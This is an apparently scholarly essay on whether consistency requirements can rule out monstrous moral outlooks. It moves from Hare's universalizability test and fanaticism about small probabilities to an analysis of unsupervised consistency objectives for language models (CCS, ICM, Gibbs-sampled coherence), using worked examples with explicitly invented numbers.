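The developer could try to catch the candid egoist with a stricter rule, under which two "ought" answers count as contradictory whenever people can't carry out both. This would rule out the answer that Ann and Ben each ought to take the last dose. But it would also rule out the answer that two mothers each ought to try to get the dose for her own child, so it would penalise ordinary parental loyalty along with egoism. R. M. Hare proposed a different requirement, that the egoist imagine being in Ben's place.

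## Fanatical views that pass the test of universality

Hare thought that anyone who uses "ought" in its moral sense takes on two commitments. One is universalizability, so she has to make the same judgment about every case with the same general features. The other is *prescriptivity*, so she wants people to act on her judgment. If Ann sincerely agrees that Ben ought to hand over the medicine, she is also telling him to do it. Together, these commitments produce a test. Ann can say that she ought to do something to Ben only if she is willing for someone to do the same to her when she is in Ben's position.

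### The creditor who might be a debtor

Hare's main example, from his book *Freedom and Reason* (1963), is explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. Alan owes money to Beth, who owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If Beth just decides to have Alan locked up, there may be no argument against her. But if she says that she *ought* to do it, she accepts a principle such as "creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to recover the money". Under that principle Carl should imprison Beth, which she is unlikely to want.

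The argument still works if Beth has no debts, because her principle also covers how she should be treated if she were in Alan's situation. This makes Hare's test harder to evade than one that only swaps names, which someone can pass by favouring "the person who owns the lighthouse". Beth could say that creditors should imprison only red-haired debtors. Her principle would still be universal, since it names nobody, but she would have to accept prison for herself if she were a red-haired debtor.

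A rational egoist fails the test too, at least if she makes moral claims. Ann can't say in Hare's sense that everyone ought to keep their own medicine unless she is willing for Ben to keep his when she needs it. Caligula fails unless he is willing to be burned when he is the prisoner. But Hare accepted that anyone can escape the constraints of morality by making no moral judgments, so both of them can avoid the test by not using the word "ought". Philosophers call a person who does this an amoralist.

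### The Nazi who would accept his own death

Hare knew that some people whose moral judgments pass the test are still monstrous. In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of the same book, Hare (1963) distinguishes interests from ideals. Beth's interests include staying out of prison. An ideal is a view about what the world should be like, whoever gains or loses by it. Beth gives way because she cares about her interests, but someone who cares more about an ideal than about their own interests might not.

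Hare's example is a Nazi who believes that all Jews should die. Hare thought that most Nazis, if shown convincing evidence that their own parents were Jews, would find that they didn't really accept this principle. But a few might say that they and their families should then go to the camps too. Hare called these people fanatics. He thought they were rare, but admitted that his argument couldn't refute them.

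Telling the Nazi that he would feel differently if he were a victim doesn't help, because he can agree that he would beg for his life and add that nobody should listen. What he *would* want as a victim can differ from what he wants *now* to happen if he ever becomes one. Peter Singer has argued on Hare's behalf that since moral judgments don't describe facts on Hare's theory, the Nazi can't claim that his ideal is any truer than his victims' wishes. That seems right, but the Nazi can go on holding his ideal without claiming that it is truer.

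Decent people reason in the same way. A judge who gives long sentences to drunk drivers may think he should go to prison too if he ever kills someone while driving drunk. He knows he would plead for leniency, and he hopes the court would refuse. Most people would admire him. So the Nazi's fault can't be that he sticks to his principle when he imagines being its victim.

A developer could give a language model a version of Hare's test by describing the same case several times with the model in a different role each time. A model that favoured whichever role it had would change its answer and fail, while one with a fanatical outlook would give the same answer every time and pass. The test is also easier for a model than for the Nazi, because Hare requires sincerity, and a model can produce the sentence "I should die too" whether or not it has any preference about the matter.

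### One hundred victims and one fanatic

Hare later tried to close this gap. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argues that anyone who makes a moral judgment about a case is prescribing for everyone in it, so she must consider it from each person's position. This requires knowing what it is like to be each person, including how strongly that person wants things. Hare adds a new premise that if she fully imagines being someone who wants not to die, she will acquire an equally strong preference not to die if she is ever in that position. Once she has done this for everyone, she has preferences matching all of theirs, and she can settle conflicts among them as she settles conflicts among her own desires, by favoring the stronger side.

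Suppose that a fanatic wants 100 people dead, and that his preference has a strength of 1,000 on some scale, while each victim's preference for staying alive has a strength of 20. If he fully imagines being each victim, he acquires 100 preferences of strength 20 against the killing. These add up to 2,000, which outweighs his 1,000, so he can no longer sincerely prescribe the killing. He could do so only if his original preference were stronger than 2,000.

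On Hare's view, a fanatic who won't give up his ideal has either failed to imagine his victims' lives or given the ideal extra weight because it is his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare treated this extra weight as a kind of egoism. He allowed that one person's preference might be strong enough to outweigh everyone else's, but thought this improbable. His argument leads to a form of utilitarianism on which people should satisfy preferences as far as possible, counting everyone's equally.

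The same sums can also favour the fanatic. If he wanted to kill only 49 people, their preferences would add up to 980, less than his 1,000. He could also outweigh the original 100 victims with the support of neighbours who aren't fanatics. If 1,001 of them each preferred the victims dead with a strength of only 1, his side would have 2,001 against 2,000.

Hare could avoid this by counting only what people want for their own lives. The neighbours' and the fanatic's wishes would then count for nothing, and the victims would win however few they were. The encyclopedia entry notes that Hare sometimes asks only for impartiality between people's interests, which is close to this. But he claimed to derive his theory from the logic of moral words, and it is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could determine whether the neighbours' preferences count.

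### Does imagining a wish mean sharing it?

Hare's later answer depends on the premise that if a person fully imagines someone else's preference, she will have an equally strong preference about what happens to her if she is in that position. In his contribution to *Hare and Critics* (1988), Gibbard separated this premise from the rest of the argument, named it conditional reflection, and questioned whether it was a conceptual truth. A person can apparently know exactly how much she would want something in a given situation without now wanting to have it in that situation.

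A woman who plans to hand over her keys if she gets drunk seems to foresee a wish to drive home without now sharing it. Hare could reply that she does share it, but that it loses to a stronger wish to be alive tomorrow. This may be true of her, but the Nazi can describe himself differently. He knows how badly he would want to live if he were a Jew, and he says that knowing this gives him no wish at all to survive in that case. If he is wrong about himself, he has made a mistake about psychology without contradicting himself.

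Hare thought that he had, because of what he took "I" to mean. In his view, if I suppose that I am Napoleon, I already side to some extent with what Napoleon wants, such as winning at Waterloo. If I didn't side with him at all, I would be thinking about another person. The Stanford entry raises two difficulties. If my being Napoleon is a possible situation like any other, it is odd that logic should dictate my attitude to it. And if the word "I" made me side with Napoleon completely, I could never say that men like him should lose. So Hare needs the word to make me side with Napoleon only partly, and with everyone else at Waterloo to the same degree, and he has no clear way to show that it does.

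Another encyclopedia's entry, *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)*, describes *Moral Thinking* in harsher terms, as a book that "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic". The criticism is fair, because Hare's premise amounts to the moral principle that everyone's preferences matter equally. The principle is attractive, but the Nazi rejects it without misusing any words. A developer who built this principle into a test would be giving the model a value.

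If Hare was right about imagination, Caligula couldn't know everything he is supposed to know and remain quite so cold. Fully understanding what it is like to be burned would give him a strong wish not to be burned if he were in the prisoner's place. But he isn't the prisoner, so he could have that wish and still want to burn the man in front of him. Only universalizability would require him to treat the two cases alike, and it binds him only if he makes moral judgments.

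### A tiny chance of saving 10³⁰ lives

Hare's later answer adds up preferences without limit, so the preferences of enough people can outweigh anything. This usually protects victims. But combined with a standard way of dealing with risk, it leads to a conclusion that philosophers also call fanatical, in a different sense of the word.

Small risks can be worth taking seriously. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes Kayla, a woman with a slight cough. It is probably an allergy, but it could be COVID-19, so she misses her mother's birthday party to avoid infecting her grandfather. She is almost certainly disappointing her mother for nothing, but she still seems to be doing the right thing.

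Suppose someone must choose between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble that has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The usual method is to multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them, which gives the gamble an expected value of 10¹⁰, or ten billion, lives and the safe option an expected value of one. By this measure the gamble is ten billion times better, even though someone who had taken it once a second since the Big Bang would have less than a 1% chance of having ever won.

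*Fanaticism about small probabilities* is the view that a gamble is worth taking however small the chance of winning, provided the prize is big enough. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it more exactly. For any probability above zero and any finite amount of value, there is a larger finite amount such that getting it with that probability, and otherwise getting nothing, is better than getting the smaller amount for certain. Wilkinson traces this use of the word to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prefer to call the view *recklessness*, which also helps distinguish it from Hare's fanaticism. Hare's Nazi would be a fanatic even in a world without risk, while a reckless person may have no ideal beyond saving lives and may never want anyone to suffer.

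Someone whose moral views pass the test of universality could still do terrible things. Russell describes an argument by Bostrom that starts from how many people could one day live in our part of the universe. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future by one in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. A person who acted on this would let 100,000 people die and would almost certainly achieve nothing.

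### The devil's 50,000 offers

Many people find this absurd and would just save the one life. Wilkinson thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment he cites, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is good evidence that people neglect risks they ought to worry about, though someone could admit to neglecting a 1% risk and still be right to ignore a 1 in 10²⁰ chance.

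The preference axioms don't settle the question, because a person whose utilities have an upper limit can satisfy all four and still refuse the gamble. But other principles that most people accept make it hard to refuse. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story in which you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years, at 99.9% of the previous probability, and you accept again. After 50,000 such trades, your ticket offers an unimaginably long life with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

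Each trade seemed to be an improvement. If they all were, and "better than" is transitive, then the last ticket is better than the first, which is what a reckless person believes. You could instead say that at least one trade was bad, even though it multiplied the prize by ten and barely changed the odds. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timidity*. The only other option is to deny transitivity and say that every ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first. The devil could money-pump someone who went further and preferred the first ticket to the last.

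### The price of refusing

Most people who want to avoid recklessness choose some form of timidity. They might say that the value of extra years or extra lives has an upper limit, that people should be very cautious about risk, or that they should ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring small probabilities. But the result depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. If the devil offers you a 50% chance of ten happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. If you ignored every one, the offer would be worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the view by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, except to break ties, but this version is still timid.

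There is also an argument against timidity in general. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of producing a golden ticket that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might think the raffle is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now suppose the golden ticket is changed to save 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is surely better. A second change makes it save 100,000 people, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand changes like these, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, and saves nobody if the ticket malfunctions. If every change was an improvement, this final raffle is better than the original, and the timid person was wrong.

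Wilkinson's argument about scale is harder to answer. Suppose someone would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, but wouldn't give up saving 1,000 lives for certain for the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying the numbers of lives in the first choice by 1,000 gives a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of saving 10³³. This person accepts the first gamble and refuses the second, although the two choices have the same structure. If each extra life is worth as much as the one before, it is hard to see what could justify the difference.

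She could avoid this by saying that no prize at those odds is worth giving up any certain benefit, even curing a single headache. But then, somewhere between 1 in 10²⁰ and certainty, two almost identical probabilities must differ enormously in importance. For example, a 30% chance of saving a trillion people might be no better than a 30.0001% chance of curing one headache. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than taking the original gamble.

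Someone who thinks value has an upper limit will deny that each extra life is worth the same. But she then has to say how close the world already is to the limit, which depends on things she can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough wonderful things happened long ago in distant galaxies, it might hardly matter whether anyone helped the hundreds of millions of people now living in extreme poverty. Wilkinson makes the same kind of objection with ancient Egypt, since nobody should need to study its history before deciding whether to save a child.

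### Not knowing about the past

Wilkinson's last argument is aimed at people who agree that a known past makes no difference to such choices. It relies on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. This principle is very hard to deny, and many theories that reject expected value accept it.

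Suppose a donor refuses the 1 in 10²⁰ gamble and saves one life for certain. She cares about the total value of the world, including what happened in the Indus Valley during the Bronze Age, and she is extremely uncertain about how good or bad that was. If she is uncertain enough, saving one life barely changes the probability she assigns to the total reaching any given level. The gamble can raise that probability by slightly more at every level, in which case stochastic dominance implies that she should now take it.

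But if archaeologists discovered exactly how good life in the Indus Valley had been, she would go back to preferring the safe option, whatever they found. So she has to take the gamble while knowing that she would reject it if she learned more. Wilkinson thinks rationality requires her to skip the research and make the judgment she knows she would reach.

The donor's uncertainty has to be very large for this to work. With a 1 in 10²⁰ chance and one life at stake, it would have to be spread over about 10²⁰ lives, far more than any Bronze Age civilization could have contained. Uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is a better candidate. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that this uncertainty is enough for a wide range of gambles, including ones with a 1 in a billion chance of success.

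### Replies to the reckless

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because the wins eventually outweigh the losses, but nobody lives long enough to win at odds like these. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, so the gains from fanatical choices would eventually outweigh the losses if enough people made them. Even so, at odds of 1 in 10²⁰, everyone now alive could take the gamble every day of their lives and almost certainly no one would ever win.

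Russell's objections are more serious, because he shows that the principles behind these arguments cause problems for everyone. Beckstead and Thomas rely on the idea that what happens in distant places shouldn't affect which of two local options is better. Russell calls the general form of this idea *separability* and shows that it leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

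His example compares a good lottery with a worse one. In the good lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The worse lottery has the same probabilities but always creates one life fewer. Separability implies that having the good lottery both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having the worse lottery in both places.

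But the two worse lotteries can depend on the same tosses. Someone tosses an extra coin. If it lands heads, the lottery here creates one life, and the distant one creates one fewer than twice as many lives as the good lottery would have. If it lands tails, the two lotteries swap outcomes. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as the good lottery would have, the same total as two copies of it. So the pair of good lotteries is better than the pair of worse ones, even though both pairs always produce the same total.

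People can keep separability if they apply it only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, and this restricted principle still supports recklessness. But Russell suspects that any good reason to believe the restricted version is also a reason to believe the general one.

He makes a similar point about the Indus Valley. Wilkinson criticises the donor for making a choice that she would reject whatever she learned, but reckless people must sometimes do this too. Both the good lottery and the worse one have infinite expected value, so someone who maximises expected value prefers either lottery to any number of lives it could actually create. Suppose she has a ticket for the worse lottery, and she pays a trader a small fee to swap it for a ticket to a separate run of the good one. The good lottery then runs and creates some finite number of lives. Whatever that number is, she would rather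 have an unplayed ticket for the worse lottery, so she pays another fee to exchange her result for one. This is a money pump, because she ends up where she started with less money.

So consistency puts pressure on both cautious and reckless views. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can reject fanatical gambles in every case without giving up one of three plausible principles: that betterness is never circular, a minimal version of the dominance principle, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He adds that a positive argument for even a weak form of fanaticism requires considerably more contentious assumptions. Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange".

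## What a consistency objective computes

Training a model for consistency requires a formula that scores a set of answers, and the choice of formula affects which monstrous outlooks can score well. One early formula requires only that a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also measures how well a pretrained model can predict each answer from the others. A more recent formula uses the probability that the pretrained model assigns to the whole set of answers.

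### Opposite answers with the same score

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for correct answers in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than in its output. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its activations contain enough information to answer correctly. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small formula called a probe then converts the model's activations for each statement into the probability that the statement is true.

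Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. A computer adjusts the probe's weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities that the statements ending in "Yes" and "No" are true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. The second term is zero only when the probe gives one of the two statements a probability of zero. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

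Suppose the question is whether it is wrong to torture a stranger for fun. If a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + 0² = 0. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1, its loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + 0² = 0. The same is true of every other question, so a probe with a perfect score on a thousand questions keeps that score if someone swaps "true" and "false" throughout. Reversing the sign of the probe's weights is enough to make this swap, because it turns every probability p into 1 − p.

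Burns and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't specify which side means "Yes". When they tested the method, they scored the probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers, but only to choose between two options. For factual questions, anyone could make that choice by checking how the probe answers a simple question about cats. In ethics, the same choice could be between a decent outlook and its exact reverse.

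They add that one could in principle identify the two sides without labels by using conjunctions. This is plausible because a conjunction is true only if both its parts are. If half of a set of unrelated claims are true, only about a quarter of the conjunctions of two of them will be true, so the side with most of the conjunctions must be the false one. But Caligula uses "and" correctly. He accepts that it is fine to burn prisoners, that it is fine to starve them, and that both are fine. So although this test could detect a probe that has truth and falsehood backwards, it wouldn't detect a person who has right and wrong backwards.

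CCS worked fairly well on factual and linguistic tasks. Burns and colleagues tried it on ten datasets, none of them about ethics. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When they filled one model's prompt with wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy didn't fall. So the probes usually picked up something closely related to truth, even though the loss alone didn't require it.

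Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by following any rule that sorts questions into two groups. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for questions in one group, and does the reverse for the other, which makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The rule could sort questions by their correct answer, by whether they have an even number of letters, or by what Caligula would say. They also proved that one can alter any imperfect probe to follow any such rule without changing its loss, using a slightly corrected version of the formula.

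The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A simple probe may not be able to count letters from a model's activations, for example. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and similar methods find in practice. They asked models about the sentiment of film reviews and randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many CCS probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy. In another experiment, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

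These results suggest that the probes pick up whatever is most prominent in the activations. Before training a probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the probe doesn't just learn to recognise the words "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that this removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, and that CCS implicitly assumes the next most prominent one is knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also cite a finding that a standard statistical method, which looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most and ignores the consistency loss, is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. If so, the consistency requirement contributed very little to the method's performance. A developer who used CCS on moral questions would be assuming that the most prominent feature represents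 what is right, rather than what some character in the text approves of.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS, and they designed ICM to address it by requiring much more than logical consistency. ICM works with labels instead of activations. It gives a set of labelled examples the following score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

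Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to each label when that label is hidden and the model is shown all the other examples with their labels. A label that the model predicts with certainty contributes 0, and a less predictable one contributes a negative number, so the highest possible total is 0. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

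Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check it, again in both directions. Marking the claims in favour of honesty and correct code as true, and the others as false, gives a high score. Reversing all four labels would introduce no contradictions and would also follow a single pattern. They attribute the original labels' higher score to the pretrained model assigning them a higher probability. So counting contradictions leaves the same ambiguity as the CCS loss, and the pretrained model's probabilities resolve it.

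The penalty for contradictions is still needed, because a set in which every label is "true" is very easy to predict. When the task was to judge which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, the search without this penalty almost always ended with the same label on every example. A consistent sadist follows the only two consistency rules the paper uses, that two responses can't each be better than the other and that two different answers to the same question can't both be correct.

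Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of labels, and each further question doubles the number, so a computer can't try them all when there are thousands of questions. ICM searches as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and fix any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an example, which may or may not have a label already. Unlabelled examples that could contradict existing labels have a much higher chance of selection.
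3. Give it the label that the pretrained model finds most probable after seeing the other labelled examples.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare all the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score. This may mean changing the old label.
5. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by some amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues.
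6. Return to step 2.

Accepting some changes that lower the score helps the search escape a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted in the first round and about a 2% chance in the thousandth. When the search ends, the developer trains the model on the resulting labels.

Mutual predictability makes a large difference. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, models trained on ICM's labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. But ICM finds only concepts that the pretrained model already connects with the question. Wen and colleagues invented a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the pretrained model had no information about this preference.

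In a further test, they compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The model performed much better with ICM's labels. They suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, match the model's own idea of what is correct. If so, ICM applied to moral questions recovers the pretrained model's idea of what is right, along with any mistakes in it.

### The probability of a whole set of answers

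Qiu and colleagues use a related measure that is easier to analyse. Suppose a model answers several questions in order, and call the answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Their coherence is:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

By the chain rule of probability, this equals the logarithm of the joint probability, the probability that all the answers occur together. For true probabilities, the order of the questions doesn't matter. But language models follow the chain rule only approximately, since changing the order of examples in a prompt can change their predictions.

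The most coherent set of answers can leave out the most popular answer to every question. In an example from the paper, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both their burgers and their fries. The rest avoid mayonnaise and split evenly between mustard and some other sauce for burgers, and between ketchup and some other sauce for fries. So 35% choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, more than the 30% who choose mayonnaise for each. But only 17.5% choose mustard and ketchup together, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers.

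Coherence also measures how briefly one can describe a set of answers. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable messages, and a message with a probability of 1 in 8 takes three bits, or binary digits. In general, the number of bits is the coherence without its minus sign, rounded up. Maximizing coherence therefore means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description. Answers that follow a simple pattern tend to have short descriptions, because the later answers can be predicted from the earlier ones and so add few bits. Caligula's answers could have a short description too, if the model's pretraining data included enough characters like him for it to predict the rest of his answers from a few.

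Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical procedure, to find coherent sets of answers. It starts with some answer to every question. Many times over, the computer picks a question at random, deletes its answer, and draws a new one from the model's probabilities given all the other answers. A developer can sharpen the probabilities before each draw by raising them to some power, β, and rescaling them to add up to one. With β at 2, for example, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1.

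In the long run, the procedure visits each set of answers with a frequency proportional to its joint probability raised to the power β. When β is 1, the procedure reproduces the pretrained model's own probabilities, and when β is very large, it spends almost all its time on the most coherent set. Reaching that point can take a very long time, because a sharply peaked distribution makes it hard to move from one coherent set to another. Even short runs can help, though, as when forty rounds raised a small model's accuracy on new school mathematics problems from about 30% to between 38% and 40%.

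ICM predicts each answer from all the others, while coherence predicts each answer only from the ones before it. Suppose two questions always receive the same answer, and "yes" to both is as likely as "no" to both. The coherence of answering "yes" twice is −1, because the first answer has a probability of one half and the second is then certain. Its mutual predictability is 0, because each answer is certain given the other. If "yes" to both had a probability of one in a million, its coherence would fall to about −20, but its mutual predictability would still be 0. So a set of answers can be extremely improbable and still get a perfect ICM score, as long as each answer is certain given the others.

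Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures largely agree when there are many loosely related questions, because seeing more answers then adds little to what the model can already predict. That may be true of mathematics problems, but it is less likely to be true of a moral outlook with a few very unusual answers, where seeing one of them can change the model's predictions about all the rest.

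### What the theorem about priors guarantees

All these probabilities come from a prior, which here means the probabilities that a model gives to whole sets of answers before the search begins. With a pretrained model, this is the pretrained prior. Qiu and colleagues prove a result about how the prior affects accuracy. Suppose a developer has N questions with correct labels, and she chooses the set of answers that best combines agreement with those labels and a short description. Let B be the number of bits that the prior needs to describe the completely correct set of answers. Then, except with some small probability δ, her accuracy on all the questions is at least:

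1 − √[(4B + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

If she has 10,000 labels, the correct answers take 100 bits, and δ is 1%, the formula guarantees an accuracy of about 80%. Under a worse prior, where the correct answers take 1,000 bits, it guarantees only about 37%. If they take 2,500 bits, the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The quality of the prior therefore depends on how few bits the correct answers take under it, not on how coherent its most probable answers are.

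The correct answers aren't known in advance, so a developer can't calculate B. Qiu and colleagues' main theorem instead assumes that some process generates correct sets of answers with various probabilities. Among methods that favour short descriptions, the best guarantee comes from the prior whose probabilities are closest to those of this process, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits used when coding with the wrong probabilities. (The published formula has the wrong sign on another term, but that term doesn't depend on the prior, so the conclusion still follows.) They conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice of prior, because it has learned from the largest available sample.

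The paper acknowledges that its theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance in unusually bad cases, and another method could still do better in typical ones. It doesn't compare coherence with other methods under equal conditions. The guarantee also depends on having labels, so it doesn't apply to a developer who has none. For that case the paper offers only a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. Training on labelled examples changes the prior, so maximizing coherence under a trained prior may be roughly equivalent to using those examples again, provided the number of unlabelled questions is suitable.

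Proving the conjecture would still leave a difficulty for moral questions. "Accuracy" in the theorem means agreement with answers from the process that generates the data. In arithmetic, that process could produce correct sums. But a model learns about ethics from what people have written, and if most of them had defended slavery, answers that defended slavery would count as accurate. The theorem could then guarantee that the model's answers agreed with those writers, but not that the answers were valid.

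Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method could settle on any coherent set of falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained prior makes most such sets improbable, because these sets conflict with so much of what the model has read. They add that this works only if the correct set of answers has a shorter description than the average set drawn from the prior, and that otherwise the search may end in something coherent but false.

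They add that people have usually exposed mistaken ideologies by finding incoherence in them, such as the conflict between slavery and universal human rights. But a slave owner could also have removed that conflict by denying that the people he enslaved had rights, as many did. In a language model, the prior determines which of two conflicting judgments changes.

### One monstrous outlook against sixteen humane ones

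An example with invented numbers shows how the most coherent outlook can conflict with almost all of the prior. The numbers are not evidence of how common monstrous outlooks are in a real model.

Suppose a developer asks five yes-or-no questions. The easy one is whether it is acceptable to torture a stranger for fun. The four hard ones are whether it is acceptable to eat meat, to lie to spare a friend's feelings, to break a promise in order to help a stranger, and to buy luxuries instead of giving to charity. On every humane outlook, the answer to the easy question is "no", but humane outlooks differ on the hard ones. The hard questions allow 16 patterns of answers, one for each humane outlook. These outlooks share 90% of the prior probability equally, so each has 5.625%. The remaining 10% belongs to a single monstrous outlook of total disregard for others, on which the answer to all five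 questions is "yes".

| | Monstrous outlook | Best humane outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 10% | 5.625% |
| Coherence (log₂ of the probability) | −3.32 | −4.15 |
| Mutual predictability (log₂) | −0.64 | −4 |

The monstrous outlook is the most coherent, even though outlooks that reject its answer about torture have 90% of the probability. The humane outlooks agree about torture, but their probability is split 16 ways. If the developer had taken the most probable answer to each question separately, she would have got the right answer about torture.

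ICM's measure favours the monstrous outlook by a wider margin. That outlook's answer to each hard question is certain given its other answers, because nobody else approves of torture, so those answers contribute 0. Its answer about torture is a little harder to predict. The monstrous outlook, with a probability of 10%, and one humane outlook, with a probability of 5.625%, both answer "yes" to all four hard questions. The monstrous outlook has 64% of their combined probability, so it scores log₂ 0.64, or −0.64. For most humane outlooks, the answer about torture is certain, but each hard answer is a coin toss even given the others and contributes −1, for a total of −4. The humane outlook that answers "yes" to all the hard questions scores −5.47, because its answer about torture is less certain. None of the outlooks breaks a rule against contradictions, so ICM's penalty for contradictions doesn't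 change the ranking.

Gibbs sampling can reach the monstrous outlook in small steps. Suppose the developer starts with the most probable answer to each question. The monstrous outlook's 10% probability makes "yes" more likely than "no" on each hard question, by 55% to 45%, so she starts with "yes" to everything except torture. If the computer then redraws the answer about torture, the model gives "yes" a probability of 64%, based on the four other "yes" answers. Once that answer changes, the hard answers can't change, because only the monstrous outlook still fits. The sampler can leave that outlook only if the computer picks the torture question again and draws "no". The chance of drawing "no" each time the question comes up is 36% with β at 1, but only 1% with β at 8.

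Sharpening therefore raises the monstrous outlook's long-run share from its prior value of 10% at β = 1 to about 16% at β = 2, 38% at β = 4, and 86% at β = 8.

### What the result depends on

Asking more hard questions could make this worse, because each one doubles the number of humane patterns and halves the probability of each pattern. With k hard questions, the monstrous outlook is the most coherent whenever its share of the prior exceeds 1/(2^k + 1). This threshold is about 5.9% for four questions, 0.1% for ten, and less than one in a million for twenty. Adding easy questions wouldn't help, because every humane outlook would answer them the same way, so the 16 patterns would keep their probabilities.

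Under ICM's measure, adding easy questions would raise the monstrous outlook's score. With one easy question and four hard ones, that outlook needs a share of only about 0.4% to score highest. Suppose the developer adds a question about burning prisoners, and again only the monstrous outlook approves. Its answer about torture then predicts its answer about burning with certainty, and vice versa. Its mutual predictability rises to 0, the highest possible value, however rare the outlook is. This assumes that the prior contains no one who approves of torture but not burning, and a real model's predictions would never be that certain. ICM's search might also miss the monstrous outlook, since it doesn't try every set of labels, but that outlook would still have the highest score.

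The example also assumes that the monster's answers never vary. If the 10% were split equally between two monstrous outlooks that answered the hard questions differently, each would have 5%, and every humane outlook would be more coherent than either. The assumption is questionable, because a sadist, an egoist and a Nazi would disagree about many cases.

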